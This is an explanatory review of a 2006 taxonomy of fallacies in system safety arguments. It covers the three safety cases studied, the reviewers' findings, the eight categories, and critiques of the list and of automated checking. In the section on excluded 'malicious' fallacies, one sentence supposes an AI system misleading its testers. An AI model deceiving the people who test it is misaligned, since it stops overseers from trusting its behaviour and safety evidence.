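# Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease's taxonomy of fallacies in system safety arguments

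## The three safety cases the authors examined

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* lists 33 reasoning errors, in eight categories, for people who write or review the argument that a system is safe to operate. William Greenwell, John Knight, C. Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease built the list from existing catalogues of fallacies and from their own reading of three real safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about nuclear waste. They presented the paper at the International System Safety Conference in Albuquerque in the summer of 2006. Greenwell and Knight were computer scientists at the University of Virginia, where Pease was a graduate student of philosophy, and Holloway was an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center.

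Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease read three safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In 2007 the UK Ministry of Defence adopted a similar definition, quoted by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, that also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The builder or operator of a system normally writes the safety case, and an independent assessor or a regulator looks for flaws in it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that now use safety cases.

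A claim is a statement that the writers of a safety case assert and must support, either with further claims or with evidence such as test results and operating records. For a hospital infusion pump, the top claim might be that the pump will not give an adult patient more than the prescribed dose. Two sub-claims could support it: that the software caps the flow rate, and that a valve shuts if the software fails. A test log would support the first, and a bench trial of the valve would support the second.

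Engineers often draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which diagrams how the claims of a safety case rest on sub-claims and evidence. Rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. A parallelogram can explain why the writer split a claim in a particular way. GSN came from the University of York, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club now maintains it as SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, point out that software can check the shape of a GSN diagram, for instance whether every path ends in some evidence. Software cannot determine from the shape whether the text in one box supports the text in the box above.

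Fallacies occur in that gap. A fallacy is a recognisable kind of faulty inference that leaves a claim unsupported but doesn't show that the claim is false. If the bench trial in the pump example had used a different model of valve, the pump might still be safe, but a reader of the safety case would have no good reason to think so.

### From accidents to arguments

Greenwell and Knight took up the subject after their analyses of accidents involving failed systems suggested that safety arguments sometimes contain incomplete or faulty reasoning. The one system they single out in the 2006 paper is a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is flying too low.

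Greenwell and Knight describe the history of such a system on Guam in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?* On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 struck a hill on its approach to the island's airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The warning system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had suppressed all warnings within 54 nautical miles to stop nuisance alarms. This left a working ring one nautical mile wide. When investigators later simulated the approach with the warnings restored, the system raised an alert 64 seconds before impact. They concluded that this was enough time for controllers to tell the crew and for the crew to act.

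The investigators attributed the crash largely to pilot error. Greenwell and Knight focused more on the FAA's assumptions. Aviation authorities rely on several imperfect barriers against this kind of crash, including cockpit instruments, spoken altitude call-outs, the other crew members and the warning system on the ground. These barriers are extremely unlikely to all fail at once, provided that they fail randomly and independently. FAA staff had disabled one barrier without considering how that affected the safety argument for the whole set.

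The writers of a safety case add up the risk from the events they have anticipated. Greenwell and colleagues argue in their 2006 paper that if a system then fails through an event nobody anticipated, its safety case must have had a defect. The defect could be a missing fact or a wrong number, but they suspected that bad reasoning was common too and set out to test that.

### How the authors chose and read the safety cases

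Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease searched for publicly available safety arguments and found eight, from fields that included air traffic management, car engineering, commuter rail and nuclear engineering. They picked three that were organised clearly enough for people without expert knowledge of the field to follow. Two of the authors, identified only as reviewer A and reviewer B, read all three separately, highlighting any passage where the reasoning looked faulty and writing a short note on the problem. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which ones described real fallacies, which they named using the philosopher T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight had already described a case study of three industrial safety cases in a 2005 university report with the same title as the conference paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety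 Arguments*.

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, produced the safety case for Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums (RVSM), a plan to halve the vertical gap between aircraft at cruising height to 1,000 feet. Emma Kelly reported in FlightGlobal before the change that it would create six new flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet and that planners expected 20% more capacity in some sectors. Forty states were due to adopt it in January 2002. The safety case is a prose document with a GSN version of the argument in an appendix. To keep the work manageable, the reviewers read only the nine-page appendix.

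The Opalinus Clay safety case concerns a possible underground repository for radioactive waste in a clay formation in the Zürcher Weinland, in northern Switzerland. Nagra, the Swiss organisation responsible for disposing of such waste, argues that the clay is stable enough to meet the safety requirements for at least ten million years. The reviewers read 22 pages of bulleted prose, with each major claim placed above its supporting argument.

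The third safety case comes from a preliminary study for Eurocontrol on whether a safety case could be written for the whole airspace of its member states. Its writers wanted to show that the airspace would stay as safe as it was if a unified organisation replaced the existing air traffic organisations. The study contains two alternative arguments for the top claim that "the airspace is safe". One goes region by region, and the other is based on the rules that govern the whole airspace. The reviewers again examined only the main GSN diagrams, which took up two pages.

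### What the two reviewers found

| Safety case | Material read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Joint list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSM | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | | 28 | 26 | 45 | 8 |

The joint list counts a fallacy once even if both reviewers marked it, so subtraction gives the last column. Opalinus Clay needs one adjustment because Reviewer A marked a passage as an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. The two reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound and removed the entry.

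Of the 45 entries in the joint list, 16 are one kind of error in the RVSM case, "using the wrong reasons", in which the writers offer evidence that does not support the claim directly above it. Another ten, across the two aviation cases, involve ambiguous or misleading language. Most of the rest are irrelevant material, missing evidence and conclusions drawn from too little evidence.

Nagra's document fared much better than the other two. Both reviewers found it the most compelling, and the criticisms of it are milder. A panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to study, and the reviewers wanted to see which ones the panel had rejected and why. The document's writers also called their treatment of uncertainty conservative without giving evidence, and they assumed that anyone who dug into the repository in the future would have roughly present-day technology. Greenwell and colleagues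 concede that this last assumption is hard to avoid over such a long period.

The two reviewers mostly found different fallacies. Only 8 of the 45 fallacies on the joint list, or 18%, were marked by both reviewers. In the RVSM diagrams, each reviewer found two cases of misleading language, but they had none in common.

The reviewers' 18% agreement rate depends partly on how a repeated error is counted. Fifteen of the 16 "wrong reasons" were instances of the same inference by Eurocontrol's writers. Reviewer B marked it every time, while Reviewer A marked it a few times (four, judging from the totals) and then decided to ignore it. If A had kept marking it, the two would have shared 19 of 45 findings, or 42%. But the repetition also inflates the total. Counting it as one error leaves 31 distinct findings, of which the reviewers shared 5, or 16%, which is probably the better measure of whether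 two readers spot the same faults.

Greenwell and colleagues call the disparity significant. They used two reviewers to collect a fuller set of fallacies, not to measure consistency, and they suggest that A found a greater variety because A knew more about logic and argumentation. The reviewers agreed on all 45 after discussion, so their results differed at least partly because each had missed errors the other noticed. With so little overlap, a third reviewer would very likely have found more.

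### Two of the errors

In the RVSM case, Eurocontrol claimed that there was "sufficient direct evidence" that the design of the flight-crew training was valid. The diagram places four premises beneath this claim, but according to Greenwell and colleagues, only one is relevant to it. The other three state that various aspects of the training programme have been specified. Even a complete specification of the course doesn't show that it would prepare a crew to fly with half the usual separation.

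Eurocontrol could have replied that a design must be specified before it can be validated, so the three premises are a necessary part of the support. That seems fair, but it would only reclassify the fault from irrelevant evidence to insufficient evidence. The claim would still depend entirely on the one remaining premise, while a reader who saw four boxes under the claim would probably think it well supported.

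The whole-airspace study contains a different kind of error. It concludes that the airspace is safe because each region within it is safe. But aircraft cross between regions, and at the boundary one controller hands the flight over to another. An aircraft could have an accident during the handover even if every region followed its own safety rules perfectly. The argument from whole-airspace rules had the same flaw. Both reviewers marked both arguments as fallacies of composition, the only kind of error in the study on which they agreed completely.

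Yuan and colleagues later put this pattern into formal logic so that a program could search for it. They classify "Part one is safe and part two is safe, therefore the system is safe" as a fallacy unless the argument adds the premise that the parts do not interact. That premise would be false for air traffic, because regions routinely hand over aircraft to one another. The airspace study would have needed a premise that is harder to establish, that the handovers themselves are safe, and separate evidence to support it.

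### How much weight the counts can bear

Three safety cases are a small sample, and the authors chose them by hand for being easy to follow, so the results cannot show how common fallacies were in safety cases generally. The authors also give no count of the inferences they examined, so there is no error rate even for these three. Both aviation documents were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues defend including them because early drafts are the right place to catch a fallacy, which is reasonable, but preliminary documents are a poor guide to finished work. The reviewers were two of the authors, who had started from the hypothesis that fallacies were prevalent. The authors report no reply from the people who wrote the safety cases.

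The reviewers found 43 of the 45 fallacies in 11 pages of diagrams and the other two in 22 pages of prose. Each box in a diagram holds a sentence at most, so some of the support they found missing may have been in the text of the Eurocontrol documents, which they had set aside. Nagra may equally have argued better. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

Greenwell and colleagues state that they examined the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. The history of RVSM shows how different these questions can be. Peter Ladkin's *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* criticised the substance of Eurocontrol's case. Eurocontrol wanted a collision risk of no more than one in every 200 to 400 million flight hours. Ladkin argued that establishing such a figure from statistics alone requires data from about that many hours, or 10 to 20 years of European traffic. Eurocontrol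 had a few days of adjusted radar data and a short record of actual operation. Ladkin also found nothing in the case about conflicts among three or more aircraft that collision-avoidance equipment can itself cause. A non-expert with only nine pages of GSN could hardly have raised these objections. Eurocontrol's managers answered that Ladkin had misunderstood the argument and handed over the reports of a separate project, but Ladkin could not find in them the risk calculation the managers had described.

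The 29 fallacies did not mean that the airspace was dangerous. In *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, written for Eurocontrol more than two years after the change, Izquierdo (2004) estimated the risk of vertical collision at 0.8 to 2 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, against a permitted maximum of 5. Izquierdo judged the operation "tolerably safe", but warned that states were under-reporting altitude errors and that the data were too limited to confirm, with appropriate confidence, that the airspace as a whole met the target.

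## The eight categories and the 33 fallacies

Damer's textbook groups fallacies by whether the premises are irrelevant to the claim, the inference is unacceptable in itself, or the support is insufficient. The 2005 report used these groups, but Greenwell and colleagues dropped them in the 2006 paper. They found that the groups did not match the kinds of argument that occur in safety cases and helped only readers who already knew what was wrong with an argument. Some fallacies also fitted more than one group. For example, an argument that a whole is safe because its parts are safe can often be fixed by adding evidence, so its flaw looks like insufficient support, although Damer places it in a different group.

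The eight new categories group fallacies by the type of argument in which they are likely to appear. A reviewer reading a statistical argument can go straight to the mathematical fallacies without first suspecting an error. According to the paper, fallacies in the same category also tend to need similar repairs.

The paper prints one full entry, for arguing from ignorance, and a sentence or less on a few others. Greenwell and his colleagues put the remaining definitions in a separate document in 2005. Most of the definitions have to come from the general catalogues they drew on, chiefly the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, a list by the philosopher Bradley Dowden that now has 231 names. Dowden's list has no entry for faith in probability, damning the alternatives, suppressed quantification, vacuous explanation or vagueness, so the definitions of those five are inferred from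 their names. Most of the 33 are easy to illustrate with the infusion pump, whose software caps the flow rate and whose valve shuts if the software fails.

### Circular reasoning

In a *circular argument*, the claim is one of its own premises. Yuan and colleagues give a typical pattern: the system is safe because its development process meets the standard, and the process meets the standard because the system is safe. The circle is easy to see here but harder to spot in a long safety case, where the two halves may be many pages apart and worded differently. An audit of the process that does not assume the system is safe would break the circle.

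A *circular definition* makes the claim trivially true. Suppose the pump's makers claim to have controlled every credible hazard, and their glossary defines a credible hazard as one that the design can control. No fact about the pump could make that claim false, so a reader learns nothing from it. The makers should define "credible" by likelihood and severity before they consider which hazards they can control.

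### Diversionary arguments

These arguments contain so much irrelevant material that a reader may overlook how weak the real support is. An *irrelevant premise* has no bearing on the claim above it, like the three statements about course specifications in the RVSM training argument. A *verbose argument* obscures its point with too much detail. Dowden calls this a smokescreen and quotes the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who wrote that a fallacy too plain to fool a child "may deceive half the world if diluted in a quarto volume".

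Suppose the pump's makers support the claim "the valve shuts when the software fails" with forty pages on the valve's materials, suppliers and assembly. A reviewer can cross out everything that would be equally true of a valve that stuck open. If only one bench trial remains, the makers can move the other pages to an appendix and decide whether one trial is enough. A long argument doesn't necessarily commit the fallacy, and Dowden concedes that there is no recipe for telling a smokescreen from reasonable care.

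### Fallacious appeals

The six fallacies in this category all offer an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison as evidence:

- *Appeal to common practice*: a method must be acceptable because most people use it.
- *Appeal to improper or anonymous authority*: the source is an expert in some other field, has a reason to be biased, or has no name that a reader could check.
- *Appeal to money*: a part must be good because it was expensive.
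- *Appeal to novelty*: a design must be better because it is newer.
- *Association fallacy*: a product or person gains or loses credit through a link to some other product, person or group.
- *Genetic fallacy*: a claim stands or falls by where it came from, when its origin has no bearing on whether it is true.

Safety engineers often have to rely on authorities, and Dowden notes that most appeals to authority are sound. Yuan and colleagues, drawing on the 2005 report, observe that the authority in a safety case may be a person, a committee, a standard, "best practice" or the pedigree of the system. The usual mistake is to rely on an authority in a field where its competence does not apply.

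Standards are the hardest case. According to *Software Safety Arguments*, engineers show that software is fit for use mainly by appealing to standards. They assume that software built to the stricter levels will have fewer critical failures, but engineers have disputed that assumption. If the pump's makers argue that the software is safe because it complies with a well-known standard, they should also say which of the pump's hazards the standard addresses and test the flow-rate cap directly, so that compliance is one relevant premise among several.

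### Mathematical fallacies

This category contains five common mistakes in arguments from probability and statistics. *Faith in probability* means treating a low probability as a guarantee that the event will not happen. The *gambler's fallacy* is the assumption that independent events even out. An engineer commits it by reasoning that, because a type of valve fails about once in ten years and one failed last month, the next failure must be years away. *Pseudo-precision* means giving a figure more digits than the data can support. In Dowden's example, a cloud is calculated to be 5,005.6833 feet wide. The Fallacy Files' *Taxonomy of the Logical Fallacies*, another of the catalogues behind the 2006 paper, classes overprecision as a form of vagueness. Greenwell and colleagues place it with the mathematical fallacies, where a reviewer checking a failure rate would look for it.

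*Insufficient sample size* means drawing a conclusion from too few cases. It is easy to commit when the cases are all successes. Suppose testers run the pump 1,000 times and it never exceeds the prescribed dose. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an overdose, the probability of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

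*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A pump with an overdose rate of 0.3% would therefore pass all 1,000 trials about one time in 20. At that rate, a hospital that gives 50,000 infusions a year would have 150 overdoses. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, so a claim of less than one overdose per million infusions would need about three million trials without a failure. Ladkin made this kind of objection to the RVSM collision figure. The pump's makers could run more trials, or claim only that the rate is below 0.3%. They could also add a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis showing that the valve physically limits the flow.

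An *unrepresentative sample* differs from the cases that the claim is about, and running more of the same trials does not fix this. If the testers used only salt water at room temperature, even three million perfect runs would be poor evidence about a thick liquid feed. The testers need to vary the fluids, temperatures and tubing as hospitals do. An engineer needs to test fewer cases when they are more alike, and Dowden points out that a single electron can represent all electrons.

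### Unsupported assertions

The paper defines unsupported assertions as claims without evidence. One of these fallacies, *arguing from ignorance*, means supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence that it is false. In the paper's sample entry, a safety case's writer claims that the team has identified every credible hazard, since there is no evidence that any other hazard threatens safe operation. The writer doesn't mention any effort to look for such evidence.

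The entry makes one exception, for arguments that cite a "sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence" that found none. Greenwell and colleagues do not say how to tell when a search is exhaustive enough, but Dowden adds a useful condition, that the search would have been able to discover the thing if it existed.

A thousand independent trials of the pump would almost certainly reveal a fault that causes an overdose in 1% of infusions, but would have only about a 10% chance of revealing one that causes an overdose in 1 in 10,000. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence against the rarer fault. To repair the argument, the writer should describe who searched and how, and limit the claim to the kinds of hazard that the search could have found.

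One argument in Nagra's safety case for the Opalinus Clay repository is that no issues have come to light that could compromise safety. Taken alone, this argument has the same form as the faulty sample. A reviewer has to judge it by the investigations behind it.

The other two entries are *unjustified comparison* and *unjustified distinction*. An unjustified comparison treats two things as alike without showing that they are alike in the respect that matters. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 could have resulted from such a faulty analogy. Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4, but its flight path produced a horizontal velocity value too large for the software to convert. An unjustified distinction treats two things as different without showing a difference that matters. The pump's makers would commit this fallacy if they dismissed a recall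 of their previous model because "this is a new model", even though both models use the same circuit board.

Yuan and colleagues repair the comparison by adding a premise that the differences between the two systems are minor. The writer then has to list the differences and support that premise, which for Ariane 5 would have meant comparing the two flight paths.

### Anecdotal arguments

A writer who argues anecdotally shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not that it holds in the rest. *Correlation implies causation* is one example. If hospitals that bought the pump had fewer overdoses, the pump may have prevented some, or those hospitals may have been better staffed. Comparing hospitals with similar staffing would help separate the two explanations.

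Two of the fallacies concern general rules: *destroying the exception* means applying a rule to a case it doesn't fit, and *destroying the rule* means generalising from an unusual case. The pump's designers would destroy the exception if they argued that the valve makes every software failure safe because stopping the flow prevents an overdose. Some patients depend on a continuous drug to keep up their blood pressure, so a closed valve is a hazard for them. The designers need to name that exception and argue separately that it is handled safely, perhaps with an alarm and a standby pump. They would destroy the rule if they concluded that pumps don't need alarms after one alert nurse noticed a blocked tube without an alarm.

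*False dichotomy* means offering two options when there are more, and *damning the alternatives* means arguing for one option by attacking the others. Both fit the category loosely, because the writer examines some of the possibilities and draws a conclusion about all of them. Suppose the makers argue that the software cap must be adequate because a purely mechanical cap would be too inaccurate. They have shown only that one alternative is worse. A design with both caps might be better than either, and all three designs might fall short of the safety requirement. The makers should test the software cap against that requirement.

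### Omission of key evidence

The arguments in this category look complete, but the writer has left out something they need. The category shares its name, *omission of key evidence*, with its most general fallacy, and the other four fallacies are special forms of that one.

The general form often means that a document is missing. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, describe software that searches development plans for such gaps. It compares what a standard requires, such as the skills of the person who designs a component, with what the plan records. They tried it on the plan for a spacecraft's attitude and orbit control system. When the software finds a gap, it recommends a correction, and engineers supply the evidence or justify leaving it out. A person still has to judge whether the recorded skills are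 good enough for the task.

*Ignoring available counter-evidence* means making a claim without addressing known evidence against it. Dowden counts both this and omission as suppressed evidence, whether the writer left the material out on purpose or by oversight. Separating the two is useful because they need different repairs. The pump's makers can test the valve if they never did so. But if hospitals have reported overdoses with the valve installed, the makers have to explain the reports, change the design or weaken the claim, because another successful bench test would not resolve the problem.

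#### Composition and division

*Fallacious composition* means inferring that a system has a property because its components have it, without considering interactions that might violate the property. As with the airspace regions, adding a premise that the parts do not interact repairs the argument.

Suppose the pump's software and its valve have each passed their own tests, but both read the same flow sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low value, the software increases the flow and the valve stays open. Both respond correctly to the reading, but the patient gets an overdose. The added premise is false here, so the repair would require a separate sensor for the valve, or evidence that the pump detects a stuck sensor in time.

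Engineers can seldom say that two parts of a system do not interact at all, so a more realistic premise is that none of their interactions can cause the hazard in question. In an example from *Safety Case Development*, the writer argues that two parallel channels are enough to meet the safety requirements "so long as the lanes fail independently". The writer states this condition explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it, and supports it with an analysis of failures that could disable both channels at once.

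*Fallacious division* is the opposite error, an inference from the system to its parts. Ten years without an overdose would not show that the valve works, because the software may never have failed and the valve may never have had to close. To test the valve, the makers would need to trigger it deliberately.

#### Oversimplification

Dowden uses *oversimplification* for any argument that hides relevant complexity. Greenwell and colleagues use it only for arguments that rely on evidence from a model of the system's behaviour without showing that the model corresponds to the system.

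The pump's makers might simulate a million infusions on a computer and find no overdoses. The simulated patients and prescriptions might be as varied as real ones. But if the simulation treats the tubing as rigid, it leaves out one way the pump could deliver too much, because real tubing stretches and releases a surge of fluid when a blockage clears.

Every model leaves something out, so the makers need to show that the omissions do not matter for this claim. They could measure a real pump across the range of pressures and fluids in the simulation, including when a blockage clears, and report how far the predictions were off. If the simulation underestimates the surge by 20%, they can correct the simulation or allow a margin larger than the error. The simulation supports no claim outside the measured range without further measurements.

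### Linguistic fallacies

Misleading language can affect any informal argument, so a reviewer has to watch for it throughout. Three of the category's five fallacies are easy to confuse. *Ambiguity* means using an expression with more than one meaning when a reader cannot tell which applies. *Equivocation* means switching from one meaning of an expression to another during the argument. *Vagueness* means using an expression with no clear boundary, even if everyone agrees roughly what it means.

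The word "failure" can produce all three:

| Fallacy | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The pump had no failures", where a failure could be a stoppage or a wrong dose | Say which is meant |
| Equivocation | Testers count only stoppages as failures; the conclusion treats "no failures" as "no wrong doses" | Keep one definition throughout, and count wrong doses |
| Vagueness | "Failures are rare" | Give a rate and a period |

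Yuan and colleagues say this problem often arises in safety cases because writers use "safety", "reliability" and "dependability" interchangeably. A pump that delivers twice the prescribed dose every time is reliable in one sense but not safe.

*Suppressed quantification* means leaving out how many cases a statement covers. "Nurses check the dose before starting the pump" could mean all nurses or most of them, and a writer whose argument relies on the check needs to give the proportion. A *vacuous explanation* restates what needs explaining, as in "The valve closes when the power fails because it has a fail-closed design." The writer can fix this by describing how electricity holds the valve open against a spring, which pushes it shut when the current stops.

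### A procedure for reviewing an argument

Greenwell and colleagues intended reviewers to learn the eight categories and look up individual fallacies only when a category fits the argument in front of them. They suggest working through an argument in roughly this order:

1. Examine the structure for circularity. The reviewer checks whether any premise repeats the claim and whether any definition makes the claim true automatically.
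2. Judge whether each premise is relevant. A very long argument deserves particular suspicion, since it may contain premises that only distract.
3. Check every appeal to a standard, practice, convention or authority. A regulator's approval of the pump for adults, for example, may have no bearing on its use for newborn babies.
4. Look for mathematical fallacies wherever the writer uses statistical evidence. The reviewer compares the conclusion with the size, variety and precision of the data.
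5. Use unsupported assertions and anecdotes as leads. Each may point to circumstances in which the claim does not hold.
6. Compare the argument with any accepted pattern that the writer has followed. The reviewer confirms that the writer has applied the pattern properly and supplied all the evidence that it calls for.
7. Look for vague or ambiguous terms. The reviewer traces each important word through the argument, because different parts may rely on different meanings of it.

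## What the list leaves out and whether it helps reviewers

Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease started from five general catalogues of fallacies, by Damer, Curtis, Dowden, Pirie and Govier. The shortest had 32 entries and the longest 107. The authors removed whole types of fallacy that they did not expect to meet in a safety argument, judged the rest one by one, and merged entries that differed only slightly. Damer's textbook lost 42 of its 60 entries on the way:

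| Step | Removed from Damer | Left in Damer | Removed from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60 | |
| Emotional appeals | 7 | 53 | 25 |
| Malicious fallacies | 9 | 44 | 47 |
| Formal and syllogistic fallacies | 7 | 37 | 48 |
| Causal fallacies | 4 | 33 | 12 |
| Other exclusions | 7 | 26 | 69 |
| Near-duplicates merged | 8 | 18 | 34 |

Greenwell and colleagues kept 104 of the 339 entries in the five catalogues and merged them into 33 fallacies, so each fallacy on the final list comes from about three catalogues on average. They take this overlap as a sign that philosophers agree on which fallacies typically occur. They may be right, but the catalogues cover arguments of every kind, so agreement among them is not evidence about the mistakes engineers make.

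The paper gives the least explanation for its largest group of exclusions. Two authors separately reviewed the "other" fallacies and dropped 69 entries as unlikely to appear in safety arguments. The paper names ten of these and gives reasons for three.

### The grounds for exclusion

Greenwell and his colleagues assumed that safety arguments contain no emotional appeals and no deliberate deception. They are probably right that few engineers threaten or frighten a regulator into agreement. But some of the errors they call malicious can be made by accident, such as the straw man, which is answering a distorted version of an objection. Suppose a hospital reports that an infusion pump delivers too much when a blockage clears, and the makers reply that it never does so in steady running. They may have misread the complaint, but their reply is just as faulty as a deliberate distortion. The assumption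 also covers only the people who write the argument, not an AI system that might mislead its testers.

"Style over substance", which Greenwell and colleagues class as an emotional appeal, seems a real danger in this field. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers of very long safety cases can slip into checking the presentation instead of the argument.

Greenwell and colleagues left out errors of deductive logic because an engineer can write a purely deductive argument in symbols and have a computer check it. But the engineer may not have done this. Most safety cases are in ordinary language, and a writer can easily say, "If the software were correct, the pump would pass this test. It passed, so the software is correct." This is affirming the consequent, one of the excluded errors, since faulty software might pass the same test. It is also unclear which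 errors should be excluded, because lists of formal fallacies vary. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, cites one textbook that counts begging the question, or circular argument, among its eight formal fallacies, yet the taxonomy includes it among its 33.

Still, the three safety cases give some support for excluding formal fallacies. Graydon sorted the 45 findings by kind and concluded that none of the kinds was strictly formal.

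The case for dropping causal fallacies is weaker. Greenwell et al. say that safety arguments rarely try to show that one event causes another, except by inferring a cause from a correlation. But engineers routinely use fault trees, which start from a hazard such as an overdose and work back to the failures that could produce it. *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) lists questions to ask about a fault tree, and the first is whether it represents the causes accurately. Any claim that a safeguard works is also causal. If the pump's makers conclude that the valve stopped overdoses just because the overdoses stopped after they fitted it, they commit *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, which the taxonomy excludes.

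Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease dropped wishful thinking because writers are very unlikely to commit it explicitly. An engineer is unlikely to write that a pump must be safe because the company has already sold it. But wanting the pump to be safe can still influence which tests the company runs and which complaints it follows up.

Two other excluded labels account for 7 of the study's 45 findings. *Hasty inductive generalisation*, which accounts for four of them, means drawing a conclusion from too little evidence. Greenwell and his colleagues dropped it because its definition is broad enough to cover most of the other fallacies. That is a fair reason, since a writer learns more about what to fix from "insufficient sample size" or "unrepresentative sample".

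Greenwell and his colleagues give no reason for dropping *drawing the wrong conclusion*, which accounts for the other three. A reviewer could file such a case under "irrelevant premise", but that label suggests the wrong repair. Suppose a trial shows that the pump's valve shuts when the power fails, and the makers cite it as evidence that the valve shuts when the software fails. Calling the trial irrelevant suggests deleting it, but the makers should keep it under a claim about power failures and run another trial for the software.

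### Three groups or eight

Greenwell and colleagues objected to Damer's three groups of fallacies (relevance, acceptability and sufficiency) partly because the groups overlap, which can lead reviewers to incompatible repairs. A reviewer who classifies an inference as a relevance fallacy would remove it, while one who classifies it as a sufficiency fallacy would ask for more evidence.

Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease describe their eight categories as "largely orthogonal", meaning that a fallacy in one is unlikely to belong in another. They reason that the type of an argument stays much the same, while the way a fallacy undermines it depends on the context.

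False dichotomy is a difficult case for this claim. The taxonomy lists it under anecdotal arguments, which generalise from some circumstances to all. A writer who says that the pump needs either a software cap or a mechanical cap is not generalising in this way. The writer has left out the design with both caps, which looks like omission of key evidence, and has offered nothing to show that there are only two options, which looks like an unsupported assertion. An argument based on a thousand trials with salt water at room temperature fits the definition of an anecdotal argument very well, but the taxonomy lists "unrepresentative sample" in the mathematical category.

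This overlap does little harm by the authors' own test, because the makers have to consider the missing design whatever the reviewer calls the false dichotomy. The categories "unsupported assertions" and "omission of key evidence" are a more serious problem. They name what is wrong with an argument, but a reviewer has to notice that something is missing before using either one. This was one of the objections to Damer.

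### Two versions under one title

Later writers have mixed up the 2005 report and the 2006 paper, which share a title. Yuan and colleagues credit the three groups to a 2005 version, which they cite as a conference paper from Yokohama. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, credit the same groups to the 2006 paper, although Greenwell and colleagues rejected those groups in it.

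Gohar and colleagues almost certainly used the 2005 version of the taxonomy, so their use of it is not evidence of how well the 2006 version's eight categories work. They list the same 18 fallacies that Yuan and colleagues take from the 2005 version. Two of these, hasty inductive generalisation and drawing the wrong conclusion, are on the 2006 paper's list of exclusions. A third, confusing necessary with sufficient conditions, is not among the 33 fallacies in the 2006 version either.

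### The missing trials

Greenwell and colleagues planned to measure whether the list helps by asking students and professional engineers to review a set of safety arguments and mark the fallacious ones. They would then compare an experimental group's scores with a control group's. They do not appear to have published any results, and twenty years later there is no experimental evidence that the taxonomy makes anyone a better reviewer.

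In the 2005 report, Greenwell and colleagues applied their earlier taxonomy to the three safety cases from their case study. This shows how to use the taxonomy but is a poor test of it, because the same three cases had informed it.

A proper trial would need to count false alarms as well as correct findings. One of the two original reviewers marked a sound argument in the Opalinus Clay case as an argument from ignorance, and a reader looking for 33 named fallacies might make that mistake more often. Yuan and Kelly consider this a general weakness of looking for fallacies, since many arguments that fit the traditional fallacies appear to be good.

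Evidence is lacking for safety cases themselves, as well as for this list. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified safety cases by theory and by "plausible, common-sense arguments".

### Checking arguments by machine

Some researchers have tried to make software do part of the reviewing. Yuan and colleagues propose to detect six fallacies by translating the text in each box of a GSN diagram into predicate logic, a notation for stating that objects have properties or stand in relations. They built the vocabulary by counting the frequent terms in the whole-airspace study. In their notation, slightly simplified, the argument from safe parts to a safe system is:

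isSafe(part 1) ∧ isSafe(part 2) ⇒ isSafe(system)

The program would recognise this pattern and search for one more premise:

isNone(interactions between the parts)

If the premise is absent, the program reports a fallacy of composition. It would detect an improper authority by looking up the cited standard in a database of what each standard covers. Yuan and colleagues report no test of either method.

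The composition rule could help find a premise that a writer forgot, but it cannot show that the premise is true. The airspace argument would pass the check if it included the false premise that the regions do not interact. Graydon argues more generally that a theorem prover cannot determine how things in the real world interact.

Graydon also gives a short program that proves something absurd. Its premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are adjacent to rivers, and that anything of a given kind is adjacent to whatever that kind is adjacent to. The computer derives that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is adjacent to a river. Each step follows the rules, but "bank" changes meaning between the first premise and the second. Yuan and colleagues hope to reduce such errors by giving words like "safe" and "reliable" separate predefined symbols, but a person still has to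 choose the right symbol for each sentence.

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, cites the disagreement between the two reviewers in the 2006 study as a sign that human review is not very reliable, and wants a computer to verify that the conclusions of a safety case follow from its premises. The study is weak support for this proposal, because the reviewers disagreed about vague wording, irrelevant evidence and missing evidence, and a proof checker would not have settled those disagreements.

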